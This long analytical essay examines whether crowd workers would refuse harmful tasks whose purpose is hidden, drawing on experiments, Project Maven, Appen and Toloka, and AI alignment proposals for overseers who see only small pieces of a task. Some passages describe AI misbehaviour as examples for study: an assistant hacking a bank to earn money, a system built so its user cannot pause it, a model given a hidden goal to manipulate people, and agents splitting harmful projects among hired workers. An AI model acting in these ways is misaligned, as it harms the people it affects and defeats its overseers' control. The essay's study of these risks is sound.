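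These students all faced the same choice, so the experiment tested shared responsibility without dividing a job into different pieces. The model can still be applied to the face-matching search. Suppose a worker learns the purpose and can earn $10 by doing 1,000 of the 14.4 million sets at a cent each. She has a 1 in 14,400 chance of receiving the set containing the protester. If she reasons like the students in the model, she will refuse only if preventing the arrest is worth more than $144,000 to her. If there is also a 90% chance that someone else will do any sets she turns down, preventing the arrest has to be worth more than $1.44 million to her.

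Few people would work this out, and those who overestimate their influence as much as the students did would refuse more readily. But a worker could care a lot about the protester and still keep working.

### Who gets the blame

A worker might still refuse to do her part if she expected other people to blame her. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested how people assign blame when one person hands a decision to another. In groups of four, player A could give everyone five points, give nine each to A and player B and one each to the other two, or let B choose between these splits. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from whoever they thought deserved it.

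When A made the unfair choice directly, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A left the choice to B and B was unfair, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Player As seem to have expected this, since 17% handed over the decision when nobody could punish them and 56% did when someone could. Handing the choice to a die protected them less. They lost 2.98 points if the die came up unfair, compared with 4.64 if they made the unfair choice themselves.

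So a requester might escape blame by letting others do the harmful part, but that blame wouldn't necessarily fall on the workers. B knew exactly what the choice meant and could have prevented the unfair result, whereas a face-matching worker has no say in what the police do with a match. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. If a search is split among thousands of replaceable workers, almost every worker's responsibility would be close to zero, even though the search couldn't happen without workers.

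Intermediaries don't always protect the decision-maker from punishment. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott ran a similar game in which a spokesperson sometimes announced a decision they hadn't made. Recipients then punished both people more for unfair decisions, apparently because of how the spokespeople delivered the news. But the recipients knew who both people were, whereas someone arrested after a crowd-work search probably wouldn't learn that workers were involved.

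In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this general difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they helped to cause and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Telling workers the purpose would remove the excuse of ignorance, but outsiders would still have to decide how much one worker who compared some faces had caused.

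### Refusing with full information

Telling workers the purpose would bring back some of the objections that dividing a task prevents, but probably not all. Everyone in the mouse experiment knew what their choice could do, yet refusal was about a quarter less common in groups. Of the students who decided alone, 67 of 124 (54%) refused the money, compared with 53 of 128 (41%) in groups. The effect of refusing fell much further, from one mouse saved for each student who refused alone to none in the groups.

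Knowing about these pressures may not help much either. Blass describes an unpublished experiment from 1982 in which Shelton had 24 people read a detailed summary of Milgram's work and answer questions about it. She then asked them to supervise a teacher in a similar experiment. They knew that the learner was acting, but not that the teacher was too. As the shocks increased, the teacher became distressed, complained of stomach pains and begged to stop. Twenty-two of the 24 ordered the teacher to continue to 450 volts.

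Seeing other people refuse made a much bigger difference. When two colleagues defied Milgram's experimenter, only four of 40 participants went to the end. The participants saw that a person could stop, though they didn't learn what the shocks were for. Crowd workers who never meet wouldn't see anyone refuse, even if every task came with a full and honest description.

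## What happened when crowd workers were not told the purpose, and would they have refused?

In October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a crowd-work company later renamed Figure Eight, with instructions for labelling them. Google used the labels to train software to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. The software was for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to help analysts get through thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. Leaked documents obtained by The Intercept describe a system in which an analyst could click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

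Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. Clients could choose to show their names, but most stayed anonymous. One former worker said the platform usually gave some reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it, but never named the company that would get the data. Such a reason can be true without helping a worker decide whether to object, since "helping machines recognise buildings" describes both Maven and making a street map.

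Google's own employees did find out about Maven, and more than 3,000 of them, a little over 3% of the workforce, signed a petition asking the chief executive to cancel it and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Executives then announced that they wouldn't renew the contract after its first phase.

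The people who knew about Maven protested and got much of what they wanted, while workers who didn't know labelled the images. Knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups differed in almost every other way too. Google's engineers had well-paid jobs and could find others. Crowd-work sites paid as little as $1 an hour and treated workers as contractors with no right to benefits or a minimum wage. The engineers shared an employer and could petition its chief executive, whereas Figure Eight's workers were scattered across countries including Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, on a platform that gave them few ways to question anything. Google also needed its engineers more than Figure Eight needed any one labeller. On the other hand, a worker in Venezuela or Russia might have had stronger objections to helping the Pentagon than an engineer in California.

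Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers after the news about Maven came out. This is very weak evidence that they didn't mind, because the news in spring 2018 was about Google, and The Intercept didn't report the crowd workers' part until 2019. A worker who had outlined buildings for an unnamed client in October 2017 would have had to guess that these were the images in the news.

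### Appen and the missing link

In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center in February 2026, reporters found that US military agencies had awarded Appen contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. One, worth $145,000, was for language data connected with the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications. Two others specifically mentioned Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of Somali telephone conversations, with transcripts, for building speech recognition systems. The other was for an Air Force research project on using speech and audio in military applications.

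Ismail, a refugee, was one of the Somali speakers in Kenya who transcribed recordings for Appen. His friends kept asking one another what the work was about. He had no way to ask the client, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. Hassan, who also worked on Somali projects, said the company told people how to do the task but not where the data was going.

Asking a manager might not have helped much either. The reporters interviewed nine former Appen managers, who all said the company closely guarded the details of its military work. One of them, called Will in the article, ran teams of Somali workers. He knew some projects were for military agencies and mostly thought of them as peaceful. On one project, though, he felt as if he was "part of a war somewhere", and he couldn't find out more. A rule that managers must answer workers' questions honestly would have achieved little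 here, because Will didn't have the answers.

The reporters acknowledge that they couldn't connect any worker they interviewed to a particular military contract. Ismail worked for Appen at various times between 2015 and 2018, and his transcripts could have gone to the Air Force, to a company making a voice assistant, or to both. One military unit answered the reporters' freedom of information requests with 720 pages that were entirely blacked out. The article's headline says that gig workers "have been helping" the US military, but the text says only that they may have been.

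The evidence about Toloka, a platform that hosted tasks for two of Moscow's surveillance suppliers, is firmer because the platform showed which client had commissioned each task. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the European Union had sanctioned both suppliers, NTechLab and Tevian, in July 2023 for contributing to the detention of protesters. Workers discussed the tasks openly, but their discussions were about how to do them, and they posted videos to teach one another. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* explains that reporters used news headlines that flashed across the phone screens in these videos to show that the work had continued after the sanctions.

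OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, has linked facial recognition to the detention of 454 people who protested against the jailing of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2021. The client's name and the number of detentions are known, but nobody can say which worker's boxes helped to catch which protester, or whether they helped at all. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024), Toloka said that its European, Swiss and American companies had never served the surveillance firms, and that a Russian subsidiary of the technology group Yandex had handled them.

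### A worker who stopped and one who couldn't tell

Krystal Kauffman, whose suspicions began with footpaths in a desert, had enjoyed working for the requester GeoHIVE on Mechanical Turk since late 2016. Kauffman had studied geology, and the early tasks involved finding whales, nesting cranes or tortoises in images taken from above. The request for "border crossings" came several years later and paid between 25 and 65 cents for each set of 10 to 15 images.

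Kauffman completed a few sets while trying to think of possible benign purposes, such as bringing food and water to people crossing the desert or seeing where roads were needed. None was convincing, and Kauffman stopped working for GeoHIVE. After quitting, Kauffman looked into the company, as other workers were also doing, and found that it belonged to Maxar, a satellite company with contracts from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense.

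Kauffman therefore refused based on an inference from the images and instructions, before knowing who the client was. The contracts make the inference more plausible but don't prove it, and Kauffman accepts that the project may have been a good one. The account is also one person's recollection, and Kauffman went on to research data work and now campaigns for workers to be able to opt out of weapons and surveillance projects. People who noticed the same footpaths and kept working had little reason to write about it, so we can't judge from this account how common refusal was.

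Fatma, the Syrian refugee in Bulgaria, had fewer clues about the purpose of her work, because almost any user of satellite images might want her labels. When Miceli asked whether the images showed Syria, Fatma whispered that she hoped the work wasn't for weapons. Her manager said the company had a policy of turning down warfare projects, but it had accepted a client whose website mentioned surveillance drones as well as air transport. Such a policy can only screen out uses that a client mentions or someone at the company looks up.

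Acting on a suspicion was also harder for Fatma than for Kauffman, who could skip one requester and take the next task on the list. Fatma lived in a refugee camp and worked part-time for a company that had recruited her there. If she had left, she would have given up that job over software that might have been for civilian aircraft.

Workers have objected more readily when the harm was visible in the material. Miceli mentions Venezuelan data workers who reported anonymously in 2022 that Roomba robot vacuums were taking pictures of people in their homes, and that human workers were looking at the pictures. They could see the harm in the pictures without knowing what the client planned to do with the labels.

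### Why clients keep quiet

Clients of these platforms mostly have commercial reasons for hiding what the work is for. AI companies say that secrecy protects their competitive edge, which is plausible, since a rival who knew what data a company was collecting could often guess what it was building. The Brazilian journalist Tatiana Dias describes what workers see in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026). Listings often omit the final client and give the project a nickname. A project called "Spoofy Doo" offered people in Egypt $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Another paid people in six countries to photograph and film their own identity documents, at $25 for Americans and $7 for Indians, and workers were not told where the pictures would end up. Workers who accept a task often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement that stops them from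 discussing it elsewhere.

Subcontracting can hide a task's purpose even when nobody intends to hide it. The Dutch research organisation SOMO found at least 30 data-work suppliers serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 18 of which worked for Amazon. Each company in such a chain passes on what the next one needs to do its part. The Maven images went from the military to Google, then to Figure Eight, and then to the workers, whose instructions covered only how to outline objects.

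This secrecy differs from Christiano's. He wanted to limit what a person reads, because a message might corrupt the reader. A non-disclosure agreement limits what a worker may tell other people, but it doesn't stop a client from showing her a long and manipulative document. Ismail listened to two-minute recordings and Fatma studied whole satellite images, which is far more than a low-bandwidth overseer could safely see. They still didn't know what they were working on, and they didn't have the protection that a narrow view is supposed to give.

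Telling workers more also has different drawbacks in the two settings. In Christiano's design, the client's name and the project's purpose would use up most of what a person could safely read. In commercial work, that information might help a competitor or embarrass the client, but workers could label the images just as well if they knew it. An employer could also tell workers in confidence, as employers do with other trade secrets. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain with a hundred thousand strangers than with an office of fifty, but that isn't a reason to tell them nothing.

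Requesters may also worry that people who know more will leave. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowd tasks involving violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing material. These designers had no shared standard for warning workers, and some gave much more warning than others. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) describes a similar conflict between workers, who want clarity and control over what they see, and designers, who fear that detailed warnings will put people off.

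Both studies are about risks to workers' well-being, not the purpose of the finished system. A worker who opens a task full of messages to a suicide helpline will discover what it contains. If designers hesitate to disclose content she will see anyway, they have even less incentive to disclose a purpose she would never discover.

### What a good purpose does

The designers' worry can be tested. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to mark small objects in medical-looking images. The workers didn't know it was an experiment. The software put each of them at random into one of three groups:

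- One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers.
- Another group watched the same instructions with no purpose given. The cells were just "objects of interest".
- The last group also got no purpose, and learned that the requester would throw their work away.

Before starting, everyone had to watch the whole video and pass a short quiz, both unpaid. They then earned ten cents for the first image, nine for the next, and so on down to two cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

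| | Cancer research | No purpose given | Work thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked very accurately | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

More people took part when they were told the work had a good purpose, and they did more of it for less money, but they weren't clearly more accurate. People who were told their work would be thrown away were less careful, but about seven in ten still did some.

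Leaving out the purpose reduced participation by only about four percentage points (the gap between the first two columns). The true effect of knowing might be larger, because some people who weren't told the purpose worked it out or made one up. One assumed the objects were cells and found that "kind of interesting". But a requester with something to hide could evidently say nothing and still find plenty of workers, most of whom are used to not being told.

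Such a requester could also lie. The images in this experiment were ten doctored look-alikes, and the workers who thought they were helping cancer researchers were taking part in a study of motivation. The deception was mild and invoked a good cause, but it worked. If giving a false purpose attracts more people than giving none, a rule that requires requesters to state a purpose will need a way to check that it is true.

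None of this shows that workers would refuse a task because its purpose was bad. They might work harder for cancer research and be indifferent to every other purpose.

### Asking workers to do something wrong

Some experiments have asked crowd workers to do things that looked harmful. In a study by Lasecki and colleagues, one task sent workers to copy a credit card from somebody else's task. The share of workers who did so fell by roughly half when the card looked real. When the first task only asked workers to do the second one and report back, 73.8% did. The study had 1,140 workers in total, with at least 140 in each condition, and each task paid five cents.

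The same researchers also tried to get workers to sabotage the second task, which asked them to type out a handwritten word. In one version, the word was a scrawl that could be read as "fun", "sun" or "gun". The first task told workers to type "sun", although the right answer was "fun". Workers complied as often as with the plain request (75.0%), and "sun" became the most common answer. In another version, the word was clearly "length", but the first task still told workers to type "sun". Far fewer people returned to finish the first task, and of those who saw the word, only 28% typed "sun", while the rest answered correctly.

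These workers damaged another requester's results when they couldn't see the harm, but mostly refused when they could. This result, from random assignment on a real platform, is good evidence that hiding a wrong makes people more likely to take part in it. It is weaker evidence that conscience led workers to refuse, because they may have been protecting themselves. A worker who types "sun" under the word "length" risks having the second requester reject the work, and one who copies a stranger's credit card might be committing a crime.

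A follow-up study, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015), again found that about a third of workers would hand over sensitive-looking information from another task, and that raising the pay doubled that share.

### The closest test so far

Cohn, Stoop and Rahman (2022), in *Disinformation for Hire*, came closer to asking what workers do when they know that a job is meant to mislead people. In February 2021 they paid 1,200 American workers on Mechanical Turk $1.20 each to draw a graph of COVID-19 infections in California. Five days later they offered the same people another job, in one of three versions, with about 400 people in each:

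- an accurate graph of COVID-19 deaths, for $1.20
- a graph of deaths with the numbers changed to make the curve look flatter, for $1.20
- an accurate graph of deaths, for $0.60.

All the workers learned before accepting the task that the graph would go on Facebook and Twitter. They didn't know that they were in an experiment. The researchers never posted any graphs, because their ethics board wouldn't allow it.

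Seventy percent of the workers completed the accurate graph at full pay, and 61% completed the falsified one. About 30% were evidently too busy or uninterested to do either job. Allowing for this, Cohn and colleagues estimate that 87% of the workers who would have drawn an honest graph were willing to draw a dishonest one (61/70), and that the other 13% declined for ethical reasons. Those who took the dishonest job did it thoroughly, removing 52% of the deaths on average.

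With 400 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percentage points. Still, the gap is small, and that can't be because nobody saw a problem. When the researchers showed the instructions to a separate group of similar workers, 44.8% of those who read the dishonest version called the job morally unacceptable, compared with 6.0% of those who read the honest one.

These figures allow a rough estimate of two of the probabilities in the chain that leads to an effective objection. If the workers who received the job offer held the same views as those in the survey, about 45% recognised that the job was wrong. Even if the 13% who refused all came from that group, only 13/45, or about 29%, of the people who thought the job was wrong refused it.

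People also expected more of themselves than they delivered. In the survey, 88.8% said they would do the honest job and 62.6% the dishonest one. The table compares these answers with what workers did when the offer was real, and with the credit-card experiment:

| | Harmless version | Harmful version | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a credit card | 62.1% | 32.8% | 47% |
| Drawing the graph, survey answers | 88.8% | 62.6% | 30% |
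| Drawing the graph, real offer | 70% | 61% | 13% |

Surveys alone are therefore a poor guide to how many people would refuse. In *Crowdsourcing and Ethics*, Harris and Srinivasan also found in a survey that crowd workers were reluctant to do unethical tasks, then tested what might persuade them to violate someone's privacy.

Halving the pay for the honest graph cut completion from 70% to 51%, a bigger effect than asking for a dishonest one. The researchers estimated that the dishonesty deterred about as many people as a 25% pay cut would have. If a pay rise changes completion about as much as a pay cut, a client could have made up for the refusals by paying another 30 cents per graph. The 2015 result suggests that pay rises do work.

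Several things about the experiment may have kept refusals low. The workers already knew the requester from an honest job. The harm was spread thinly over strangers on social media, and a worker might reasonably have doubted that one more bad graph would change anyone's mind, although a separate survey found that people who saw one of the falsified graphs were less willing to be vaccinated. Workers might feel more strongly if they learned that their work would get a particular protester arrested. But each worker in this experiment made an entire misleading graph. A person comparing one face with five others has a much smaller part, and in Milgram's experiments people with a smaller part were more willing to go on.

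None of these experiments gave workers an innocent-looking piece of a harmful project and told only half of them what the project was. Chandler and Kapelner used this design, but the purpose they disclosed was a good one. Lasecki's and Cohn's teams changed the task so that it was itself wrong, and they didn't need to reveal what it was for. Their numbers also shouldn't be applied to Project Maven because hardly anyone defends stealing credit cards, while plenty of people think helping their country's armed forces is good. Some labellers might have worked harder if they had known the purpose.

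Some of the workers in these cases would probably have refused, as Kauffman did, but most would probably have carried on. At the rate in the graph experiment, a project that told everyone its purpose would lose about one worker in eight and take about 15% longer if it couldn't hire replacements. That would make little difference to a client like Google. It would matter more to the workers who refused, because they would not discover years later what they had worked on. Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, told the reporters investigating Appen that people keep blaming themselves after they discover what they contributed to.

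### When software hires the workers

In all of these cases, somebody between the client and the crowd knew what the work was for. With Maven, those people were at Google, and they were the ones who protested. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, there may be no such person. It lets AI agents, programs that carry out a goal through many steps with little supervision, hire people for errands and other tasks. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

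For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Ninety-nine had come through connections meant for software, although a person could have been directing some of them. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 listings, including all 99 of these. A worker therefore could not reliably tell whether she was working for a person or a program, and she saw only the description of her own task.

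Simple screening rules flagged 52 listings as abusive, with one false alarm. The flagged listings included offers to pay people for opening accounts in bulk, posing as someone else, and following or promoting things on social media. A worker could have recognised many of these as dubious from the description alone. Mehta and Deshkumar looked at what posters asked for, so their study can't show how many workers would turn such jobs down, or whether more would if they knew the larger aim.

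The harder case is a harmful goal divided into errands that all look harmless. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that a program could write hundreds of these errands and spread them among hundreds of anonymous workers in the time a person takes to write an email. The site would release the payments automatically. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the resulting chain, from user to agent to hired human, as diffusing responsibility. These are arguments about what could happen. The listings contain only hints of agents dividing up their own work, such as an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, that posted subtasks for people.

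If an agent divided a harmful project this way, the user who set the goal might be the only person who knew about it. If the agent had chosen the harmful steps itself, even the user might not know. Google had thousands of employees who could read about Maven and sign a petition, but here the only people involved besides the user would be the workers, each with a single errand.

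## Is a worker's refusal a fault or a safeguard?

If a program divides a harmful project into small tasks, a worker who refuses one may be the only person who could obstruct the project. But the requester sees only a missing answer, and would see the same thing if the worker had misunderstood a harmless task or believed a lie about it. People who build systems out of many small human contributions therefore have good reason to treat refusals as faults and try to eliminate them.

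### The case that it is a fault

A refusal can be a mistake. The man who quit Oak Ridge because he never saw any smoke was wrong about the plant, and Kauffman accepts that the border-crossing project may have been good. A worker who sees only a small piece of a project has little evidence about its purpose, and if harmful projects are rare, most suspicions will be wrong. A mistaken refusal can also hurt people, for example if the task was to find earthquake survivors.

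A person may also stop cooperating for reasons unrelated to the task, like Christiano's one-day-in-a-million urge to cause mass destruction. Such failures add up when many people contribute. If a result depends on ten people and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the result fails almost 10% of the time.

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification, which means combining people or systems that usually behave well into a group that does so more consistently. Engineers already do something similar with computers by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. That works because a calculation has one right answer, whereas a decision may have many acceptable ones. Christiano's version therefore adds a discussion:

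1. Three members talk about the problem, and each proposes an action.
2. Each member votes for every proposal they approve of.
3. The group picks at random from the proposals with the most votes.

Each of the three members has a small chance ε of having gone bad. Two or more will be bad about 3ε² of the time, which is rare enough to ignore, and exactly one will be bad about 3ε of the time. If the two good members can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the group will pick the bad proposal in a third of those cases, so it fails with probability about ε, just as one person working alone would. Any improvement over one person must therefore come from the good members recognising good proposals.

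Workers need to know a fair amount about each other's plans. When a group makes a series of decisions, choosing one member's first step can commit everyone to a plan that only that member understands. If that member can later no longer be trusted, the others can't carry on without them. Christiano proposed that the members develop a shared understanding that any of them could continue from, but this is hard to do when each person is shown very little.

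Voting overrides a lone objector much as it overrides a corrupted member. Suppose three workers compare the same faces, and one of them realises from a banner in the background what the pictures are for. She returns the task, the other two answer "no match", and the requester records "no match". Her objection could survive Christiano's discussion stage if she explained it and the others agreed, but an ordinary crowd-work platform has no such stage.

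An adversary can also sabotage a task by provoking refusals, which wouldn't work on workers who never refuse. After the Haiti earthquake, volunteers matched news photographs against pictures of missing relatives. Someone who wanted to stop them could have said that the police were using the matches to hunt for looters. The volunteers couldn't have checked this by looking at the faces, because the task would look the same either way. Voting would not help if most of them had heard the story.

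### The case that it is a safeguard

It makes sense to remove refusals only if the people running the project have acceptable aims and have designed it well.

In the 1970s Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force removed him from the class, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service. A "human reliability" requirement was supposed to weed out trainees who asked questions.

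The Air Force had a serious reason for wanting obedient crews. Nuclear deterrence depends on enemies believing that the crews will launch when ordered to. But an officer in a bunker is badly placed to judge a president's state of mind, so if crews simply obey, somebody else has to judge it. Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, argues that the public needn't fear an unstable president because it can count on the military's integrity. In effect, Kurtz is relying on refusal as a safeguard. This is more convincing for senior officers who speak to the president than for launch crews, who receive an order without the reasons for it. It is also less convincing if the service removes people who ask Hering's question.

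Refusal can protect an honest requester too. Dai imagined asking an AI assistant to make some money and finding that it had hacked into a bank, because it didn't know this was against its user's morals. Christiano replied that this assistant would be incompetent but not incorrigible, since it wasn't hiding anything to avoid correction. A human assistant who understood the request would probably refuse to hack the bank, and the user would be glad.

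Dai doubted that people could still use this kind of judgment once the task was divided among them. Dai explained that to be helpful, a person forms a picture of the user, works out what the request means, and looks for a response that respects the user's values and leaves the user in control. Much of this depends on knowledge that people can't put into words, as translation does. Dai therefore expected overseers who handle only small pieces to take requests too literally.

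### Two innocent questions

In Christiano's example of a group going wrong by accident, one worker answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behavior is best according to those values?"

Suppose the user runs a clinic, and the first worker describes her goal as treating as many patients as possible. The second worker proposes a booking system that nobody can pause, because every pause would reduce the number of patients. The first worker's description left out that she might need to close for repairs or might change her mind about growing. Both workers answered honestly, but the system that resulted from their work would prevent her from deciding to pause bookings.

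Christiano's correction was to ask what to do if the description is only a best guess about the user's values. The worker then has reason to check the guess with the owner and leave her able to pause the bookings. The worker should also notice if a plan starts to include steps to stop a "meddlesome human" from interfering. But Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what a person in this role should do.

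The danger is easy to miss. Dai had assumed that the description would already allow for uncertainty about the user's values, and thought the example had confused Saunders too. Both knew the proposal and had seen both questions, so a worker who sees only the second is unlikely to notice the danger. Christiano's wording of the safer question takes 15 words instead of eight, which exceeds the safer limit of about ten words by Saunders's conversion.

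Instinct wouldn't help much here either. A commenter on another of Dai's posts argued that gut feelings are a useful check on grand theories, because a theory may call for killing a whole class of people while "my gut says killing so many people is wrong". But people can only react this way if the plan mentions the killing, and a worker choosing the best booking system for a clinic would have no reason to feel that anything is wrong.

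### When the truth counts as an attack

Christiano defines an attack as any messages that make a person stop cooperating. Cooperating includes following instructions, being honest and volunteering helpful information. If a face-matching worker reads "Iran's police want to identify these protesters" and stops work, the sentence counts as an attack even though it is true, because it made her stop following instructions. The lie about Haiti would count as one for the same reason.

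Christiano wanted designers to search for attacks and strengthen overseers against any they found. A team that applied his definition literally would therefore record the true sentence as a weakness and train workers to keep working after reading it.

Christiano was considering people who help a user with acceptable aims. The definition causes few problems in that case, because such a user would want to hear about the hunt, but it causes trouble when the requester already knows about the hunt and approves of it.

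The natural fix is to count only deceptive messages as attacks, which classifies both examples correctly, since the story about Haiti is a lie and the sentence about Iran is true. But it would miss a threat like "We know where you live, and we will visit you if you keep working" if it were truthful, and Christiano also wanted to guard against threats.

People can also manipulate each other without lying or threatening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics such as nagging, peer pressure and making someone feel guilty. It also discusses whether choosing which true facts to present can be manipulative. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Ought's judges likewise approved false claims about films based on accurate quotations.

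Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat deception as one kind of manipulation, which also includes exploiting people's biases. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they gave an AI model a hidden goal of steering people towards one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, but it still had the hidden goal and argued for one side, which a ban on deception would allow.

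The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour in these experiments. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how likely it was to succeed, so a filter that looks for such tactics might be poor at identifying the messages that will corrupt a worker.

Counting only deceptive messages would also miss sincere mistakes. If a worker misread some footpaths as evidence of a border patrol and warned a thousand colleagues, they might all stop work for a bad reason, although nobody had deceived them.

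The EU AI Act names manipulative techniques separately from deceptive ones, and its ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the practice must also cause significant harm or be likely to. A similar rule for messages to workers could allow the sentence about Iran's police, because a worker who stops helping them find protesters harms no one, though the police would disagree about what counts as harm.

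A broader definition of manipulation might help, but philosophers haven't agreed on one. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's rationality, but objects that peer pressure and charm don't seem to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes harmful manipulation as hard to distinguish from legitimate influence.

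Guilt is the most awkward case for any test of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. "You are helping to put a student in prison" would then be a fair appeal if the face-matching task did that and it was wrong, and a guilt trip if not. Classifying the message would therefore require judging the work first, and the worker and the requester disagree about the work.

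Christiano's own discussion of arguments that are too persuasive contains a better test. He suggested that something has gone wrong if a person who fully understood how an argument persuaded them would no longer think it should have. A Haiti volunteer who learned about the lie would want to take back their refusal, whereas the face-matching worker could learn everything about the police search and still want to stop. The test also catches sincere mistakes and misleading selections of true facts. Threats would need a separate rule, because a person can fully understand a threat and still sensibly give in to it.

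A worker with one small piece of the task can't apply the test herself, because it requires full understanding. Somebody else would have to apply it for her.

### Who would judge?

The requester knows the task's purpose but has a stake in whether a refusal is judged a fault or a safeguard. A platform that earns money from requesters has a similar stake and may not know the purpose. An Appen manager named Will couldn't find out what some of his own projects were for.

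An independent body would be better placed to rule on messages to workers, if it stayed independent. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposes standards of truthfulness for AI systems and calls for institutions that can judge whether the systems meet them. It warns that political interests could capture the process and use it for censorship and propaganda. A body that ruled on messages to workers would face the same danger. For example, Iran's government could declare that the people in the photographs were rioters and that anyone who called them protesters was spreading lies.

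Even an honest judge would need to see the requester's plans, because the photographs alone don't show what the search is for. The low-bandwidth design removes the need to judge each message by keeping out almost all of them, true or false. But whoever chooses the permitted inputs also decides in advance which objections a worker will have grounds to make.

### From the worker's intentions to the designers' preparation

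Saunders moved the question further from the worker in 2019, when he described three ways of picturing the people in HCH, the idealised tree of question-answerers:

- **Mechanical Turk:** Bob, a crowd worker, receives a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, and either answers it or sends subquestions to other workers. People trust the system because Bob means well and reasons in a human way, and because others can monitor what he writes.
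- **Lookup Table:** Alice leads a team of AI safety researchers. They write down 100 million possible questions and decide in advance how to divide each one and combine the answers. People trust the system because of the team's expertise, tests and proofs.
- **Overseer's Manual:** Alice's team writes a manual on dividing questions in a corrigible way. Bob studies it and applies it while the team monitors his work. People trust the system because the team has tested how people like Bob behave after reading the manual.

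Saunders thought Bob's good intentions were not enough to justify trust, because as the tree grew, well-meaning workers might unknowingly hand control to an unsafe process. The two innocent questions are a small example of how that could happen, and a good manual might warn Bob about them.

The change also affects what Bob's refusal means. In the Mechanical Turk version, his conscience is part of the reason to trust the system, so if he objects to a question, the system is working as its supporters hoped. In the Overseer's Manual version, Bob stands in for a table too large to write down, so if he refuses a question that the manual tells him to answer, the team monitoring him has reason to record an error. Alice's team could write some refusals into the manual, but only for harms they had thought of and that Bob could recognise from his piece of the task.

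Dai replied that the two versions with more preparation also had disadvantages. Dai quoted Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had liked Christiano's approach because it aimed to learn human ways of reasoning and so might handle problems nobody had foreseen. Other approaches depended on researchers noticing and solving every critical problem beforehand. Dai argued that if Bob only follows Alice's rules, Christiano's approach depends on researchers doing this too.

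Saunders partly agreed. He thought a person with a manual would still be more flexible than a table, because a person can understand a question with a typo. A team could also add perhaps a thousand extra questions as sanity checks. But he accepted that people who each saw only a very small part of the task could notice and correct only a limited range of mistakes.

It is unclear who would check Alice's team. A bad instruction in the manual would affect every Bob who followed it, so a vote among them would confirm the mistake. Bob could learn more from reading the manual than from a single question, and he could object to it. But a manual can correctly describe how to divide questions without revealing who will ask them. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven had found out what it was for, so members of Alice's team might be better placed than Bob to object. However, Dragonfly's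 managers hid the project from some of the people whose job was to check it.

The team might also have to divide its own work. If Alice hired several hundred people to fill in the table, each would write only a small part and might understand the whole no better than Bob does.

### Which threats does a narrow view stop?

Whether it helps to limit what workers see depends on where the danger comes from:

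| Threat | Example | Does limited context help? | What can refusal do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting input | A clever argument persuades workers to sabotage the project | Usually helps, because nobody reads the whole argument | It may be exactly what the attacker wants |
| Faulty component | One worker goes wrong by chance | Mixed: she can do less damage, but colleagues find her mistakes harder to spot | It may be the fault itself, or a colleague's way of rejecting her bad answer |
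| Malicious operator | The police hide the purpose of a search | Hurts, because workers can't see the purpose | It can obstruct the harm if the workers are hard to replace |
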